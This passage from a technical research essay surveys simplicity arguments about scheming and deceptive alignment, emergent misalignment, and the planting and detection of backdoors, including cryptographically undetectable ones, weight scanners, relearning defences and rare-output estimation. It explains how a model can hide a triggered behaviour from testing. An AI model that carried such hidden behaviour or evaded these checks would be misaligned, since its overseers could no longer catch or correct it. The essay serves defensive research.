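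A milder option is to penalize the average computation per input, for example by rewarding short chains of reasoning. Hubinger thinks this could prevent deception on easy inputs, where answering directly takes the least computation, but perhaps not on inputs that need long reasoning anyway. Carlsmith gives the schemer's extra reasoning more weight than Hubinger does, and considers it more important than any advantage from having a simpler goal.

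### Does training follow a simplicity prior?

Simplicity arguments for and against hidden goals both depend on the assumption that training selects models roughly as a simplicity prior would. Without it, we can't conclude that a backdoor is unlikely because it takes 100 extra bits to describe, or that a schemer is likely because it saves 50.

The best evidence Hubinger cites for the assumption is work by Mingard and colleagues. They compared how often ordinary training finds a particular function with how often random parameters that fit the data produce it. The two probabilities were similar, which suggests that the path training takes matters less than how many parameter settings produce each function. According to Carlsmith, related experiments used a standard compression method to measure simplicity and found that random parameters produce simple functions more often than complex ones.

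There is also a theoretical result, the *Levin bound*, which says that the probability of getting a function f from random parameters is at most

2^(−K(f) + constant)

where K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f. Carlsmith suspects that it says little about networks in particular, since any probability distribution lets us give short codes to its likely outcomes. It is also only an upper limit, so it doesn't imply that every simple function is likely. And if the constant is larger than a few hundred bits, the bound can't settle a comparison between models that differ by 50 or 100.

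Other evidence suggests that the route training takes matters. Hubinger cites copies of the language model BERT that had the same training data but generalized very differently on later tests, and reinforcement learning runs that succeed or fail by chance. In 2022 Hubinger leaned slightly towards the view that the route makes little difference, and argued that deception was likely either way. The poisoning results also fit poorly with an exact simplicity prior, under which 100 documents should have been enough to plant the gibberish backdoor.

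There is decent evidence that training broadly favours simple functions, but it falls well short of showing that each extra bit of description length halves a model's chance of being learned. No experiment could measure odds of 2^100 to one directly, because nobody can train that many networks.

### Narrow and general misalignment

Researchers can measure the preference for simple rules in *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as insecure code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. The training data fit "give harmful answers" and "give harmful answers about this subject only" equally well, and the model often learns the broader rule.

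*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compared the two solutions. According to a research update from the same project, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a model trained on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and 40% of general ones. Adding good advice on other subjects didn't isolate the medical behaviour. The model was still broadly misaligned when a sixth of the examples were bad. When the researchers diluted the bad advice enough to remove the general misalignment, the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

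They got the narrow solution by adding a penalty whenever the model's predictions on other subjects moved away from those of the original model. With a strong enough penalty, it gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The researchers trained a narrow and a general version in three formats, ranging from a single added vector to a rank-32 adaptor, and compared them on three measures:

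| Measure | General solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Lower training loss with smaller changes to the parameters | Higher loss, even at the best scale |
| Stability under random noise | Loss rises more slowly | Loss rises faster |
| Further training without the penalty | Not applicable | Reverts to the general solution |

One of the researchers suggests that the narrow solution has a higher loss because its "if medical" test is imperfect. When a question about jaw pain could be medical or dental, the narrow solution has to split its probability between good and bad answers, while the general solution can put all of it on bad ones. This is still a hypothesis. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give the main result some support in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, and none produced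 a clearly less misaligned model with an equal or lower training loss.

These results support the premise that conditions add complexity to a rule. But the simpler rule was the harmful one, so the preference for simplicity spread the bad behaviour instead of removing it. This also made the behaviour easier to find, since ordinary testing can readily expose a model that misbehaves on 40% of general questions. The experiments measured parameter changes and tolerance to noise, not description length in bits. Tolerance to noise is closer to the measure of complexity used in singular learning theory.

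The preference can reverse when the training data include good behaviour in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and harmless conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the instructions asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the insecure examples. With the same instructions, it was already 22.3% when only 20% of the examples were insecure code. A model trained on poisonous recipes for fish and safe recipes for everything else behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but sometimes misbehaved when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

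Description length offers a natural explanation. When all the examples are harmful, adding a condition to the rule lengthens the model without improving its fit to the data. When harmless examples are included, they contradict the broad rule, so the condition saves more bits on the data than it adds to the model. Nobody designed these triggers, and fine-tuning on 10,000 further examples of good behaviour didn't remove the one for code. The amount of harmless data that suppressed general misalignment differed greatly from the amount in the medical experiments, so the balance depends on the model and the data.

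Two critiques limit how much we can infer about simplicity from these results. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one 14-billion-parameter model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They reproduced emergent misalignment, and training on 40 safe examples initially seemed to cure it, even against a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again, and most of the apparent cure disappeared. They conclude that emergent misalignment is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. They didn't compare narrow and general solutions, so their results don't contradict the efficiency measurements, but a superficial feature could have affected those measurements too.

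*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) raises a more direct problem, which is that "give harmful answers" may not be one short rule that every emergently misaligned model learns. Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by turning medical advice into code, reduced the effect by 52.5% on average. A question's distance from the training data in the original model's internal representation, measured before any fine-tuning, also predicted how misaligned the answers would be. Closer questions got worse answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and misalignment. The internal directions associated with misalignment were similar for medical and financial advice but nearly unrelated for medical advice and insecure code. What looks like a general solution may therefore cover only the inputs that resemble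 its training data.

### Backdoors that no training example contains

In the conditional experiments, the training data contained the cue and the bad behaviour. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*, planted backdoors using training data that contained neither. They call these *inductive backdoors*, because the model learns both the trigger and the response by generalizing.

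Betley and colleagues trained a model on benevolent goals that match those of the good Terminator in the film *Terminator 2*. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the malevolent goals of the Terminator in the first film. In another experiment, a model trained to use outdated names for birds behaved as if it were the 19th century, and cited the telegraph as a major recent invention.

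A plausible explanation is that "act as the Terminator" is a very short description of the training examples for a model that already knows the films. The change in behaviour in 1984 then follows from the model's existing knowledge and takes no extra bits. A model that behaved like the good Terminator in every year would need a longer description, to rule out the first film. If so, the backdoored model has the shorter description, and a simplicity prior favours it.

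This is the best evidence so far for one step in Hubinger's argument, the claim that hidden behaviour need not be an addition. It shows that a short description plus knowledge of the world can reproduce good behaviour in training and very different behaviour elsewhere. It isn't evidence of scheming, since nothing in the experiment suggests that the model behaved well in order to get through training.

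### The steps a compression bound could support

The exception argument depends on a hidden goal adding bits to a model's description, whereas Hubinger's argument depends on it saving bits. A compression bound takes a description length as its input, but real codes are far too crude to settle which argument is right. That would require nearly the shortest possible descriptions of two models that differ only in the hidden goal. Rounding the parameters slightly more finely adds far more than the 10 to 10,000 bits in dispute, so a real code could easily get the sign of the difference wrong.

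The bound does not directly support the assumption that training follows a simplicity prior, because the theorem holds for every training procedure, including one that always produces backdoored models. A good bound for a real network does show that training found something much shorter than a table of its training data. This is evidence against the idea behind the overfitting parody, that training picks at random from all the functions that fit the data. But Belrose, Pope and Hubinger all reject that idea already, and the bound doesn't help settle their disagreement about schemers.

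## What could rule out a rare hidden behaviour?

A compression bound depends only on a model's length and its performance on a set of samples. A clean refund model and its backdoored version can perform identically on those samples and have nearly identical lengths, so telling them apart requires other evidence. That evidence could come from the model's parameters, its training history, or the particular input it is about to answer.

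### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier that approves or refuses loans. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company may have planted a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* to ask whether the bank could ever detect it. Their backdoors are more flexible than a fixed trigger phrase because anyone with the company's secret key can change any application slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount, to get the decision they want.

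A backdoor is *undetectable* in their sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The definition has two versions:

- *Black-box* undetectability concerns testers who can run the model on any input they like but can't look inside it.
- *White-box* undetectability concerns testers who also have every parameter and all the training data.

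Any model can contain a black-box undetectable backdoor. The proof relies on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. If a model changes its answer only on inputs that carry a valid signature, then finding such an input without the key means forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The bank could test the classifier for years without finding one input on which it differs from the clean version. Even someone who has seen many altered applications can't produce a new one without the key.

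The proofs of white-box undetectability cover only particular training methods. One is *random Fourier features*, which passes each input through a fixed layer of randomly chosen waves and trains only the part after it. The company runs this method faithfully on the bank's own data and tampers only with the random numbers. Telling the tampered numbers from properly drawn ones would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe are hard. A similar result covers neural networks with a single hidden layer of random units. It assumes that nobody can efficiently solve the *planted clique* problem, which is to find a small group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

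The theorems rule out any efficient test that can tell honest models of these kinds from backdoored ones using only the parameters. But they concern a malicious trainer who deliberately uses cryptography, and they don't show that ordinary training hides rare behaviours this well. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether other popular training methods allow white-box undetectable backdoors.

The bank could get around the problem by demanding a proof that the company trained the model with the agreed algorithm, using random numbers that the bank supplied. Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training. It also helps only if the bank knows which algorithm it wants, so it doesn't suit a bank that is paying for expertise. Even if the company runs the right algorithm honestly, the model can still learn a backdoor from poisoned data.

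### Backdoors that the parameters reveal

Most backdoors that researchers study come from ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples and involve no cryptography. Several methods from 2026 find these backdoors by examining the model's parameters.

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, screened LoRA adapters (small fine-tuning updates) of the kind people share online. Without running the model, they summarized each adapter in 20 statistics, such as how strongly the update is concentrated in one direction. For each of three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, they trained a simple classifier on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters. It then correctly classified 50 new clean and 50 new poisoned adapters. By the rule of three, zero misses among 50 poisoned adapters limits the miss rate to about 6%. That limit applies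 only to backdoors made in the same way, with the same two triggers, by an attacker who isn't trying to defeat the detector.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a method that uses a fine-tuned model's parameters to identify the token most likely to belong to a trigger. It doesn't need a labelled collection of clean and poisoned models. The method identified a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small language models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. This is more useful than only classifying a model as poisoned, because an auditor can put the token into a prompt and see how the model responds.

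False alarms are harder to assess. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a harmless model also learns to recognize a phrase that appears in its fine-tuning data. A method that compares a fine-tuned model only with its base model may therefore be detecting the fine-tuning instead of the backdoor. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) adds that apparently none of the clean models in earlier tests had a harmless rule as narrow as a backdoor. A detector might well flag a model with a rule like this, such as a refund model that correctly applies a special policy to one discount code.

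These methods also need something clean to compare with. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* assumes that the base model was benign and that fine-tuning added the backdoor. When the poison is in the pretraining data, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, there is no clean base model.

### Checking one input at a time

Christiano and colleagues ask an easier question than whether a model has a backdoor, namely whether the input at hand sets one off. For an operator who can block a suspicious request or pass it to a person, an answer to that question is enough. They study it as a game between an attacker and a defender:

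1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class of yes-or-no functions.
2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with an ordinary random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function and draw further inputs from the distribution, and must then accept or reject.

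The order of these steps matters because drawing a random trigger after f is fixed stops the attacker from choosing f to suit the trigger. Suppose each function in a class refuses exactly one letter and approves all the others. An attacker who knew the trigger from the start could choose the function that refuses it as the original, and a function that refuses some other random letter as the backdoored version. Whichever way the coin fell, the defender would receive a function that refuses one random letter, along with a different letter that it approves. The attacker would have removed an exception instead of adding one, and no defender could do better than guess.

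How well the defender can do depends on the class's VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Suppose each refund model in a class approves every request up to some price limit. A single request can be approved or refused, depending on the limit. But no limit approves the more expensive of two requests and refuses the cheaper one, so the VC dimension is 1.

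With unlimited computing time, the best achievable probability of winning is

1 − Θ(VC · ε)

or one half if that is larger. The symbol Θ means that the formula is right up to a constant factor. The defender nearly always wins when ε is far below 1/VC. When ε is close to 1/VC, an attacker can use a set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, all equally likely. Changing the answer to one of them then affects only a fraction 1/VC of inputs, and the answers to the others give no hint of what it used to be.

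### Relearning and voting

The winning strategy is to reconstruct what the original function would have answered. The defender

1. draws a batch of about m fresh inputs and records the suspect model's answer to each,
2. trains a new model on those answers and asks it about the input in question,
3. repeats this many times with fresh batches, and
4. rejects the input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it.

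If the suspect model has a backdoor and m is about 1/(5ε), each batch has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the backdoored and original functions disagree. In all the other batches, every answer matches the original's, so the new model learns the original. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that a good enough learner makes errors on new random inputs at a rate of at most VC/m. This rate also applies to the trigger, because the trigger is a random input chosen independently of the learner. The models trained on batches that include a disagreement are outvoted.

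So m has to be much larger than the VC dimension, or the new models will be inaccurate, but no larger than about 1/(5ε), or they will learn the backdoor. Both are possible only if the backdoor is rare. In the proof, the chance of a wrong verdict is about 3 · VC/m, plus a term that shrinks exponentially with the number of votes. For a VC dimension of 100,000, the most that a class of 100,000-bit models can have, and ignoring the voting term, this gives:

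| The backdoor changes one answer in | Inputs per batch | Limit on the chance of a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 200,000 | No better than guessing |
| 10 million | 2 million | 15% |
| 100 million | 20 million | 1.5% |
| 1 billion | 200 million | 0.15% |
| 1 trillion | 200 billion | 0.00015% |

The same rarity helps the attacker against a compression bound. The bound cannot rule out a backdoor whose trigger appears in one input in a trillion, because no sample contains the trigger. Relearning removes the backdoor because the new models are never trained on an example of it.

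Testing can therefore cover the more frequent backdoors, and relearning the rarer ones. In this example, relearning gives a wrong verdict at most 1% of the time if the backdoor changes no more than one answer in 150 million. By the 3/n limit, about 450 million tests without an error would exclude any backdoor that causes errors more often than one in 150 million. The tests need known right answers, but relearning needs only inputs from a source that the attacker hasn't poisoned, because the suspect model supplies the answers.

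Making the voting term negligible takes around 2,000 new models. For a backdoor that changes one answer in a billion, each model would train on 200 million answers. The learner in the theorem also takes exponential time, so the theorem shows that the necessary information exists but not that extracting it is practical.

Christiano and colleagues also analyse a strategy without retraining, in which description length matters again. The defender picks a random model from the neighbourhood of the suspect one and rejects the input if the two disagree on it. The probability of picking a given model is proportional to its prior weight times e^(−m × disagreement), where disagreement is the fraction of inputs on which it differs from the suspect model. Any prior will do. With a simplicity prior, their inequalities limit the chance of a wrong verdict to

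e^(2mε) · |f| ln 2 / m

where |f| is the description length of the original, clean model. Setting m to 1/(2ε) gives about 3.8 · ε · |f|. If the clean model takes 100,000 bits and the backdoor changes one answer in a billion, that is 0.04%. The number of extra bits in the backdoor doesn't appear in the formula. A short description of the clean model helps the defender because it gives that model, and others like it, a large share of the neighbourhood.

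### What a fast defender can do

If a class of functions has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that algorithm in the vote, which makes the defence efficient. Many classes have no known efficient learner, and for some of them an efficient defence is impossible.

The main impossibility result concerns *Boolean circuits* of reasonable size, which can compute essentially whatever neural networks can. Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can change a circuit's answer on the trigger alone so that no efficient defender does much better than guessing. The proof makes the cryptographic assumptions that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that *indistinguishability obfuscation* is possible. This kind of obfuscation scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Ordinary training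 is very unlikely to produce anything so precise. But trained networks are already hard for people to read, so the Alignment Research Center's companion post, *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, treats obfuscation as a potential problem in practice too.

*Decision trees* are at the other extreme. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the bits of an input, and the answers lead to a leaf that gives the output. If inputs are uniformly random, a fraction 2^(−k) of them reach a given leaf k questions deep. The defender only has to count the questions on the way to the leaf and reject the input if there are too many.

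In a tree with 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input needs 30 or more questions is at most 1,000/2^30, or about one in a million. Suppose a backdoored tree disagrees with the original on at most a fraction 2^(−60) of inputs. The two trees disagree on every input that follows the trigger's path through both, so these inputs make up at most that fraction, and the two paths must contain at least 60 questions in total. Because the trigger is a random input, its path through the original tree almost certainly has fewer than 30. Its path through the backdoored tree must then have more than 30, so the defender rejects the trigger.

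This check takes no longer than running the tree once, and it uses no other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence *mechanistic*, because it examines how the model reaches its answer. The proof covers only uniformly random inputs, and extending the idea isn't straightforward. Thomas Read found a backdoored Boolean formula in which every individual part receives only common patterns of signals, even when the trigger arrives, so looking for an unusual pattern in any one part would not reveal the trigger.

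Practical monitors for language models also look for unusual internal activity, but no theorem guarantees that they work. *LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) monitors the 5% of an adapter's connection points that vary least on clean prompts, and rejects any input that causes a large, concentrated spike there. It needs a small set of clean prompts but no examples of the trigger. In tests on 75 adapters from five model families, it rejected few clean inputs and 98.49% of inputs that contained a trigger, missing about one triggered input in 66.

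How well such monitors work depends on the backdoor. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), all the detectors worked well on a simple trigger once the model had learned it thoroughly. On a harder backdoor, two standard detectors did little better than chance, but the paper's new method was nearly perfect.

### Why relearning may not expose a deceptive model

Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a stand-in for deceptive alignment. The original function represents a model that cooperates everywhere, the backdoored function represents a deceptively aligned model, and the trigger is an input containing a clue that training is over. At first, their theorem seems encouraging. ARC argues that if the two models disagreed at a rate well above 1/VC, they would disagree often during training, and training would remove the deceptive behaviour. We can therefore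 expect a rate far below 1/VC, and the defender wins at such rates under the theorem.

But the theorem requires a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model decides when to stop cooperating by reasoning about its situation. A new model trained on a batch that omits a random exception can learn the original function, because nothing else in the batch points to that exception. However, if the deceptive behaviour follows from a general goal plus an understanding of the world, a new model might acquire the same goal from the same ordinary answers.

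ARC is also doubtful because relearning is itself a form of training, and the worry is that training produces deceptive alignment. If hidden goals are simple, as Hubinger argues they may be, a defence that favours simple models could favour deceptive ones. Picking a random neighbour has a similar weakness, although Christiano and colleagues consider it somewhat more promising.

They are more hopeful about mechanistic defences. A defence that recognized the internal process by which a model concludes that training is over wouldn't need the trigger to be random. It could instead rely on this process being active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. So far, though, their main natural example of a mechanistic defence involves decision trees.

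The training record might also help. In the circuit construction, the attacker holds a secret key, and a defender who had it could easily detect the trigger. Unlike the bank, developers who worry about deceptive alignment run the training themselves and can record all of it. ARC suggests that this information could make detection feasible even against obfuscation, but it has no method for using it this way.

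### Forecasting from near misses

Another way to go beyond the 3/n limit is to estimate the probability of a failure that hasn't happened yet. Language models' outputs are usually partly random, so a query that once produced a safe answer may have a small chance of producing a harmful one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability* and uses the highest values in a small test to predict the highest in a large deployment.

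The prediction assumes that the upper tail of these probabilities has a regular shape, which extreme value theory, a branch of statistics, gives some reason to expect. In its simplest form, the assumption is that −log p for the riskiest query falls by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ p has fallen from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. Two more tenfold increases would take it to about 1.78, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time.

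Jones and colleagues fitted the trend to the ten highest values in each test. They generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and measured how likely several Claude models were to give a specific harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across a wider range of test and deployment sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, while those from a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries were too low 72% of the time. Similar forecasts worked for multiple-choice questions about seeking power and avoiding shutdown.

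A trend fitted to ten values from a small test is noisy, and the largest extrapolation covered about three orders of magnitude. The method also assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. For backdoors, the assumption of a regular tail is the more serious problem. The method finds failures by their near misses, and a backdoor needn't produce any. On every query without the trigger, a backdoored model can have the same elicitation probabilities as its clean counterpart, so a test that lacks the trigger gives both models the same forecast.

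*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses a related problem, estimating the chance that one fixed query produces a harmful answer. It samples from a version of the model whose internal activity has been shifted towards harmful outputs, then corrects the estimate for that shift. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it gives a harmful answer. But someone has to supply the query, and to test for a backdoor they would already need to know the trigger.

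### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study randomness in the inputs instead. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight artificial text distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution to find the true probabilities, and picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They then used each method to estimate these probabilities with only 65,536 runs of the model, usually too few for the event to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

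They compared *importance sampling* with *activation extrapolation*. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the alteration. If the event occurs in one altered input in 100, and those inputs are ten million times as likely under the altered distribution as under the real one, the true probability is one in a billion. Activation extrapolation uses the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how likely more extreme activity would be. Its best version splits each record of activity into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

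Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But it has to find inputs that cause the event, so it fails when the search is too hard. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a random-looking string determined by the input. Finding an input that produces a given hash is infeasible, but we can still estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random. A trigger made of 20 random letters is just as hard to find, which is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation despite its weaker results.

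The rankings depend partly on how one scores the estimates. Wu and Hilton used the true probabilities to adjust each method's estimates before comparing them, partly because many estimates were exactly zero, which their score can't handle. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have the true probabilities in a real deployment. In their comparison on the same benchmark, without this adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

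Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a one-in-a-billion event has nine stages, each with a one-in-ten chance given the stage before, its probability can be found by estimating those nine probabilities and multiplying them. Each stage is a level of internal activity that brings the target token closer to being the model's top choice. The estimates were less biased than those from recombination but varied more. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method scored better on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate.

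Parulekar and Liu's method samples from a fitted approximation of the model's internal activity, so it may sample activity that no possible text would produce. They say that the method is not a way to certify safety. The benchmark is also far from a realistic audit because it uses one-token events, independent input tokens and models with at most four layers.

Wu and Hilton suggest how such estimates might eventually expose deceptive alignment. Developers would construct a distribution that gives every possible deployment input some probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action under it. A random 20-letter trigger has a probability of about 10^(−28), so the estimate would have to be precise enough to distinguish that from zero, but the best benchmark results stop at 10^(−9).

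### Estimates without samples

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that estimates a network's average output without running any inputs through it. The algorithm starts from the known distribution of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, how the parameters transform it. At each layer it tracks the signals' averages, how the signals vary together, and higher *cumulants*, which describe departures from a bell-shaped distribution.

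They tested it on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, estimating how often an internal signal exceeds a high threshold. The algorithm was allowed as much computation as about 5,700 random samples require. With that many samples, ordinary sampling can't measure probabilities much below one in 5,700. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower than that, and it outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times lower. The calculation is also differentiable, so developers could in principle train a network to lower the estimated chance of a disaster that hasn't occurred in any sample.

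These networks were untrained, with random parameters, and the inputs followed a simple bell-shaped distribution. The method relies on the parameters behaving like random numbers. A backdoor is a departure from randomness that someone added on purpose or that training selected, so the current method could miss it. Wu and colleagues call trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary a key challenge. They expect that handling either will require access to the training history or to the adversary's selection process, to separate the structure in the parameters from the noise.
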